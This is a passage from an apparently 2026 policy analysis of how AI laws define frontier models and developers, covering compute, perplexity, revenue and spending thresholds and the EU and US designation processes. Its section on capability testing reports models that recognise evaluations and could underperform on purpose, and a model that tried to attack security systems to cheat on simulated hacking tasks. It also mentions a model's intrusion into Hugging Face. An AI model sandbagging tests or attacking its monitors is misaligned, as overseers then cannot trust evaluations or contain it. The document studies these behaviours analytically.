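OpenAI published no passing score. It weighed these results together and concluded that Astra met the definition. A browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems, but the loose wording did no harm here because the company chose the more cautious reading.

The rules attached to the rating explain much of the difference from February. OpenAI acted on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical capability, and the duty applied to its own research, which it could pause at once. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it read a second condition into the rule and accepted weak evidence that the model did not meet that condition. Fear of a fine probably mattered little in either case. A $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, and OpenAI had made the commitment before SB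 53 existed. The Hugging Face intrusion had also just shown OpenAI, in public, what a model with hacking skills could do.

OpenAI still made every decision itself. It rated the model, chose the safeguards and judged on 1 September that they were good enough for release, although it limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It also plans to revise the framework, which SB 53 allows.

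### How well capability tests measure danger

Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. Some of the problems are hard to fix with a better test.

A test gives stronger evidence when a model passes than when it fails, because a failure may be due to poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev and colleagues reported solving 95% of a set of school-level hacking puzzles with simple instructions, ordinary tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72% on the same puzzles. The teams used different models, so the testers' effort explains only part of the gap.

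Repeated attempts matter especially in hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked and ignore the failures. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a difficult flaw and each attempt is independent. With one attempt, the testers would most likely record a failure. With 50, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A law with a passing score therefore also needs to specify how many attempts the model gets and which version is tested. OpenAI's published results for Astra come from the version it offers to approved security professionals, which has fewer restrictions than the standard product. The less restricted version is the better one to test, since users may find a way around the standard product's restrictions.

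Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could deliberately do badly on it, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it lacked the capability.

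This is an even bigger problem for tests of how a model behaves. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set up simulated hacking tasks in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This large apparent improvement would be weaker evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere if it recognised the traps.

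Finally, a model can score well without helping people much. Two 2026 studies compared novices doing biology tasks with AI models to novices who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants worked on problems at a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices did laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

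So few people finished in the laboratory study that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models. The researchers' later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models were from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. Still, the two studies together indicate that a threshold based on written biology questions would have overstated how much those models helped people in the laboratory.

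Software showed a similar gap. Becker and colleagues at METR (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers did in their own projects. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower, even though models were already scoring well on coding tests. METR's later data pointed towards a speed-up as the tools improved.

These errors are tolerable in a first filter. A regulator could pick out any model that does well on written tests, then pay for a study of it with human participants. If the written score were the final test, some developers would face heavy duties for models that give little practical help, and a careless tester could clear a dangerous model.

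### Limits based on perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that isn't tied to any particular dangerous skill. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested perplexity as the measure for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

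Suppose a model reads "The nurse checked the patient's blood" and the text continues "pressure before breakfast". The model gave those three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 just before each one appeared. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability, with the average taken by multiplication:

perplexity = (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might have given the same words probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, for a perplexity of about 1.8. Companies usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Lower numbers are better on both scales.

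Perplexity does not become obsolete as MMLU did, because there is always new text to predict. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have not. Perplexity also reflects gains in training efficiency, which compute does not measure. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) considers it a step in the right direction from compute alone. A perplexity threshold could cover a Claude model that reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

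Under the proposal, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

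Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool and supports sharing the figures, but he objects to using it to set a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after a model's initial training. He illustrates this with OpenAI's models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores in the table are from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index of general capability.

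| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, and that it does not limit what further training can add.

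Kaplan also expects a limit to give companies a reason to start from smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially less safe. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. He notes that each company calculates loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights.

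In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight models trained to reason, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into later training. Perplexity may track capability even less closely at OpenAI. thezvi points out that the company's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

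A company could also game a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear very weak. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might disagree with the company about whether a change to the model's tokenizer or training objective counts as cheating.

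Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They answer that a neutral third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts, and that a limit which misses later training is incomplete but still useful, unless it crowds out better rules. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a limit without using them in large runs, and could then catch up very quickly when it ends. They would therefore also restrict research on those methods.

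Kaplan would replace the single number with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would answer his main objection to perplexity, but outsiders could not easily reproduce Anthropic's version. It uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group. Kaplan proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies to check figures for models that nobody else can use.

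## Thresholds based on company size or government choice

Besides a model's compute or test scores, legislators can base a threshold on the size of the company that builds it, or they can let officials decide which models belong in a tier. Three American states add a revenue threshold to their compute threshold, and the European Commission can place individual models in its upper tier. In June 2026 the US government went further and forced two models off the market with a letter to one company.

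### Revenue, spending and users

California, New York and Illinois impose heavier duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Companies already calculate their revenue and auditors check it, so there should be few disputes about the figure. A company with that much revenue can also afford compliance staff. But a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. SB 53 also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a frontier developer whose revenue jumped from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not join the upper tier until January 2028.

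Spending on AI research is closer to what worries legislators, since a company has to pay for chips and researchers before it can train a powerful model. None of the laws compared so far uses yearly research spending as a trigger, though California's vetoed SB 1047 included the cost of a single training run in its threshold.

The number of users indicates how many people a failure could affect, and the EU already uses it as a trigger for online platforms. But user numbers exist only after release, and one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Even after release, developers of open models may not know how many people use them, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

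### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest a legislature could count only spending on compute.

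Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. American regulators approve each drug separately, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill riskier. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. They think an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models, and a flaw in one model can spread if the developer uses it to train or monitor others.

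Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own models, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. A developer might also own one model that acts independently but knows nothing about pathogens, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise recommends that auditors assess the whole organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among its many co-authors, so this is not independent support.

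A company-based rule also avoids having to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability in the systems it is training or using, and report major decisions in between. Duties would also no longer depend on test results. They warn that a law that applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability gives the developer a reason not to look for one.

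Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which strengthens the case for a spending threshold. Such a threshold would still cover a company with a research budget in the billions, however efficiently it trained each model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are less convincing when they say that legislators would have to update a company-based trigger much less often. Epoch AI found that the cost of the hardware in the leading AI supercomputers roughly doubled every year. If that continues, a fixed $1 billion threshold will cover many more companies within a few years.

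Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds partly because officials must decide whether to count things like failed training runs, but spending thresholds raise similar questions. A laboratory that buys $3 billion of chips could report the whole sum in the year of purchase or spread it over five years at $600 million a year, and only the first method puts it above a $1 billion threshold. Accountants already have rules for such purchases, so legislators would mainly have to say which figure counts.

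A company might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already disregard such arrangements, for example by treating banks under common control as one. They also expect attempts to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

### A small laboratory and a large retailer

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "generic developer-level thresholds" are generally undesirable for AI. Small companies can build influential and possibly risky models, as DeepSeek did, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as headcount. Large companies in other industries could fall under the law just for trying out AI, because company-wide figures do not separate AI work from other business.

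They warn about the usual measures that ignore how the AI industry works. Spending on AI research is not one of these, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. The first is a laboratory with 150 employees, $40 million in revenue and billions of dollars from investors. It spends $700 million a year on AI research and is about to release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The second is a retailer with 9,000 employees and $2 billion in revenue. It has spent $5 million fine-tuning an open-weight model for a customer-service chatbot that three million people use each month.

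| Trigger | Laboratory | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 employees | Not covered | Covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered |
| More than one million monthly users | Not covered before release | Covered |
| SB 53's upper tier: revenue above $500 million and compute above 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered, on the most natural reading |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Not covered | Not covered |
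| AI research spending above $500 million | Covered | Not covered |

Thresholds based only on headcount or revenue misclassify both companies, as Bommasani and colleagues feared. SB 53 avoids misclassifying the retailer by requiring compute as well as revenue, but it leaves the laboratory in the lower tier, with light duties. A spending threshold treats both companies sensibly if it is low enough.

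A spending threshold is hard to set because a single training run costs much less than $1 billion. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take about 140 million chip-hours on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second and average 40% of that speed. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $280 million, and the 3.3 × 10^24 operations behind DeepSeek-V3 would cost less than $5 million. Staff and experiments add a great deal to these figures, but a threshold low enough to cover every developer that could afford a run like DeepSeek's would also cover many small start-ups.

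Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous developers, which worries them more than evasion. They would still want special rules for the largest developers even if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer for other developers, though they would support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

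Another company-based proposal, in the online law and national security publication Lawfare, would have an industry body set rules for every frontier developer and enforce them with the force of law. A company could appeal to the agency supervising the body, and then to a federal court. Legislators would still have to define a frontier developer, so the proposal would also need a threshold.

### How the European Commission can override the compute threshold

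Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can place a model in the upper tier even if it falls below the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it does not belong in that tier.

To designate a model, the Commission has to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can start the process itself or respond to an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

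- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, for instance text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
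- the number of registered end users

The Annex does not say how to weigh these criteria against each other, so the Commission has considerable discretion. For example, DeepSeek's R1 is a strong model built with little compute, and the Commission could give more weight to its test scores and the number of European businesses using it than to its compute.

The provider of a designated model takes on all the duties of the upper tier. It can ask the Commission to reassess the model after six months, but only with detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the designation. It can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts.

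When a provider notifies the Commission that its model has passed 10^25 operations, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that presents no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the tier.

A company might make this argument if it had used 1.5 × 10^25 operations inefficiently and its model was well behind the leading ones. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the argument gets easier to make for older models as the frontier advances. Dozens of models may already exceed the threshold, so the Commission could end up correcting an outdated number one case at a time.

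The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can use such a list to see whether the tier contains any models, which they could not do with South Korea's high-performance category. The Act's text does not show whether the Commission has published the list, designated a model or accepted a provider's arguments. A published list would make designations easy to check. Accepted arguments would be harder to trace, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish them and a model might also be missing from the list because its provider never notified the Commission.

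### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

President Trump, who had revoked the Biden order and its compute threshold, signed his own AI order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials must develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

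The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in that section of it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

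Deleting the covered category would therefore change no company's legal duties, so its threshold is inoperative. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the category is still useful because a government test that shows when a model has become dangerous could later support mandatory rules. It also argues that this is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order.

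Ten days after the signing, the government restricted two models without using the new category. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence to export something. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 without a licence. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

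Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written reasons. The law firm calls the government's letter the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

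The letter's legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter covered nearly all foreigners. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a person using Fable 5 receives answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

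It might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner compiled software, the form a computer runs, as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

A published rule might have given the department a firmer basis for acting. The rescinded export rule on AI diffusion would have controlled exports of model weights above a compute threshold, which developers could have checked in advance. But Anthropic has not published Fable 5's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule would have covered it. Restricting the export of weights is also different from restricting access to a chatbot.

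A legal technology company sued over the letter on 23 June. The government then allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on 27 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The controls ended through negotiation a week after the lawsuit began, so a court had little time to rule on them.

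### Licensing in practice

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, news came that the administration had approved a broad launch.

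*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events turned a voluntary programme into licensing. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation recalls predicting the same outcome when Trump signed the order.

Anthropic received a legal order, which is direct evidence of pressure. The evidence for OpenAI is circumstantial because it agreed to a request, but it had a strong reason to agree after its main rival had just lost its best model.

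Analysts at Just Security had argued that the government could not lawfully create a mandatory permit scheme without authority from Congress, and expected courts to stop any attempt that lacked plausible legal backing. They may be right about a formal scheme, but the administration got much of the same effect from one letter and one request, which left courts with little to strike down.

The administration finished the voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the government had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies involved, and says the framework covers only models whose developers keep the code private. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed it to selected technology companies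 and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it.

Protect Democracy, the advocacy group that published Allen's article, sued for the records on 1 September. Within two weeks the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

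*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) lists basic questions that were still unanswered in October, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.

### Speed against notice

Government discretion allowed a fast response in June. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's launch, whereas California's review of its AI safety laws was still calling for wider incident reporting in November, four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Officials could also respond to what they believed the model could do, without relying on a proxy such as training compute. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might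 have done the same.

Judging whether the government chose the right model is much harder for outsiders than roughly counting the models that a compute threshold misses or catches by mistake. The test is classified and the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than models that stayed on sale.

The restriction also did not distinguish defenders from attackers. The June order had told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defending their computers, including covered models where appropriate. Ten days later, the letter led Anthropic to withdraw two such capable models from both groups. The government's controls also focused on access by outsiders, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

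Companies have little warning under this system. A developer planning a training run in California can calculate whether it will pass 10^26 operations. A developer in the federal framework can at least ask officials about a model under development, but one that has never seen the framework cannot prepare for it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls it a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions that creates major uncertainty for the industry.

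Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of the government approving one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other. It also notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter, the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

Officials have a good reason to keep part of the process secret. If they published their hacking test, developers could train their models on the answers and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government was looking for. This justifies hiding the test questions, and perhaps the scores of individual models, but not who decides, how long a review can last, or how a company can appeal. The EU publishes these parts of its procedure.

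| | EU designation | US practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published in Annex XIII, without weights | Classified test; unpublished framework |
| Who decides | European Commission | NSA director for covered models; Commerce Department for export controls |
| What the company can do | Ask for reassessment after six months; go to court | Ask about a model's status under the framework; negotiate; go to court |
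| Public list | Required by the Act | Not required by the order |
| Legal effect | Upper-tier duties | None from the order; a licence requirement from a Commerce letter |

The European procedure does not guarantee a quick decision, and because Annex XIII does not assign weights to its criteria, a provider cannot know in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. But the provider can read the criteria while the model is still in training, and a court can later review whether the Commission followed them.

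Anthropic, the company with the most reason to object to the American approach, asked for a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). It did not ask the government to give up the power to block unsafe models.

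## How thresholds are negotiated and revised

A process set by statute gives companies more notice than a secret framework, but legislators still have to choose its thresholds, and someone has to update them as the technology changes. In California and New York, legislators negotiated the thresholds with governors and technology companies. Most of the late changes left fewer companies with heavy duties, and one made California's thresholds harder to change.

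### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. In his veto message, he wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting.

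SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations despite this criticism. It doesn't add a trigger based on the setting in which people use a model, or a way to bring in small models that prove dangerous. It includes only a finding that the state may need another law for smaller models later. The main change is to developers' duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, while SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. A misplaced threshold does less damage when it only determines who must publish and follow a safety plan, but it can still leave the public with a false sense of security.

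SB 53 started out broader. In July 2025 the bill let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. Amendments of 5 September rewrote much of the bill, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes for a hearing six days later. The table shows the changes that most affect the law's reach.

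| Provision | Earlier text | After the September amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Models below the compute threshold | Some included | Excluded |
| Who can change the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after a yearly advisory report |
| Critical safety incidents | Some kinds did not require actual harm | Most kinds require actual harm |
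| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The higher revenue threshold moved companies earning between $100 million and $500 million into the lower tier, where they publish no safety framework and face no fines under the Act. Excluding models below 10^26 operations has mattered more than legislators probably expected, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below that figure. The harm requirement is a large part of why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

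According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill through amendments to address its opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that they weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The sponsors seem to have had enough votes, since the Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0 and the committee had approved one 10–0. They had more reason to worry about Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill and would have to sign this one.

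Two business groups still opposed the bill at the September hearing despite the concessions, and three others said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. The committee said some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had appeared only late the week before. Anthropic, which the bill would cover, supported it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined state and foreign measures up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Such laws are easy to pass partly because companies already do most of what they require. They can still be useful because they let a state enforce practices that were previously voluntary, but they are unlikely to change much when they first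 take effect.

### New York's amendments

New York's legislators narrowed the RAISE Act after the governor had signed it. The first version covered models that exceeded a training threshold similar to California's and had cost at least $100 million in compute, as well as some distilled models. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the March 2026 amendments replaced the cost requirement and the distillation provision with California's language.

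Removing the cost requirement alone would broaden the law, because it would then cover cheap training runs above 10^26 operations. But the new text also limits the heavy duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The hypothetical laboratory with $40 million in revenue and a training run costing about $280 million would have easily met the old cost threshold, but it falls far below the new revenue threshold.

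A good argument for the change was that a company operating in both states would have one definition to apply instead of two. Illinois has since adopted the same definition. Uniform wording probably also makes the threshold harder to change, because a state that alone lowered its threshold to 10^25 would undo that uniformity and give companies an easy objection.

### Who can change the number

Legislators can keep the power to revise a threshold, hand it to an agency, or split it between the two. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains how Congress could split that power by writing a general definition into a statute and letting an agency issue a more detailed one under it. The agency could update its version as the technology changed, but it could not override the statute.

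California's *SB 1047* would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations every year updating the definition of a covered model, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The early text of SB 53 gave similar power to the Attorney General, but after the September amendments, the California Department of Technology can only advise.

The table compares these routes with those in the EU, South Korea and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives.

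| Route | Who decides | Likely time to change the number | Can it go down? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | Yes | 10^25 unchanged |
| South Korean enforcement decree | The government, without a vote in the National Assembly | About four months, judging by the first decree | Yes | Revised in July 2026, with no reported change to 10^26 |
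| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | Yearly regulations | Yes | Never took effect |
| California, SB 53 | Legislature and Governor, after an advisory report | About a year after the report | Yes | First report due by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Months of public notice and comment | No | Bill pending |

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under powers in an EU law. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

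California's process is slower than Europe's. If the Department of Technology recommended a lower threshold on 1 January 2027, a legislator would have to introduce it as a bill, both houses would have to pass it by September, and the Governor would have to sign it. Ordinary statutes take effect the following January, so the new threshold would apply from 1 January 2028. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by two-thirds in that time, compared with about 42% during a six-month objection period in Europe.

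Legislators can pass an urgent bill that takes effect immediately, but this requires a two-thirds vote in each house. The slower route is also defensible. The definitions determine who can face million-dollar fines, so elected representatives should arguably vote on them, and companies can plan better if an official cannot change the threshold every year.

Powers to revise thresholds quickly have not led to revisions either. The Commission has had its power since 2024 and had not committed to using it by April 2026, and the Korean government apparently kept its 10^26 threshold when it rewrote its decree in July. Officials may have had good reasons in each case. But a new threshold immediately upsets the companies it brings in or the safety groups who see it as a retreat, while the harm from keeping an old one is spread out and hard to see. Few people organise against a threshold that covers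 no one, and companies just below it have a strong interest in defending it.

### California's two reviews

California's Government Operations Agency published a review on 18 November 2026 under the executive order that Newsom signed in September. It is separate from the review of SB 53's definitions that the statute requires the Department of Technology to carry out.

The November report responded to the summer's incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order behind the report revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The report's main proposals concern standards, outside oversight and emergency shutdowns, but it also addresses who counts as a large developer.

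According to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, the report recommends that heavy investment in AI research and development should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. AVERI's comment appears in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, also welcomed the report's call for "fixing scoping in existing state laws".

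An investment test would close the gap that the revenue threshold leaves. The laboratory with $40 million in revenue and $700 million in yearly AI spending could join the upper tier, depending on how much investment counts as significant. But the test would not cover a rich developer that trained efficiently enough to keep all its models below 10^26 operations, because a company has to be a frontier developer before it can be a large one. That developer would remain outside both categories unless legislators also changed the compute threshold.

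The report's proposal for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow comes closer to addressing Newsom's criticism of SB 1047, since they could cover the smaller models he worried about in 2024. Their scope would depend on wording that legislators have not yet written.

No bill has followed yet, and the new legislature does not convene until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work with it in January on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. AVERI wanted faster action and asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. California already has two related laws from 2026. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The order directed agencies to implement both quickly.

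The Department of Technology must deliver the statutory review by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which lists reports that agencies owe the legislature, showed none filed as of August. The department's mandate, set out in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, gives it broad discretion. The definition of a large frontier developer should apply to "well-resourced frontier developers", and a company with billions from investors is well resourced even if it sells nothing. The definition of a frontier developer should apply to companies at the frontier, so the department would have grounds to recommend excluding a retailer that only fine-tunes someone else's model.

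The timing may weaken the review because the California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments after 1 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July and Anthropic disclosed its training figures in December. The department can still consider both disclosures, since the statute directs it to assess recent evidence, but it has only a few weeks to consider Anthropic's figures.

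### Definitions that move with the field

Legislators could define frontier models by comparison with the best ones instead of revising a numerical threshold. The law might cover any model at least as capable as the best one on sale a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's definition works in much the same way, and the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" are also defined relative to the most advanced models.

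To apply such a definition, a regulator would have to choose a set of tests, keep a record of the best score among models on sale, and compare each new model with the best score from twelve months before its release. Suppose the best score was 140 in November 2026 and 155 in November 2027. The law would cover a model released in November 2027 that scored 146, because it beat 140, even though it was well behind the best model of the day. It would not cover an equally capable model released in November 2028, because that model would have to beat 155.

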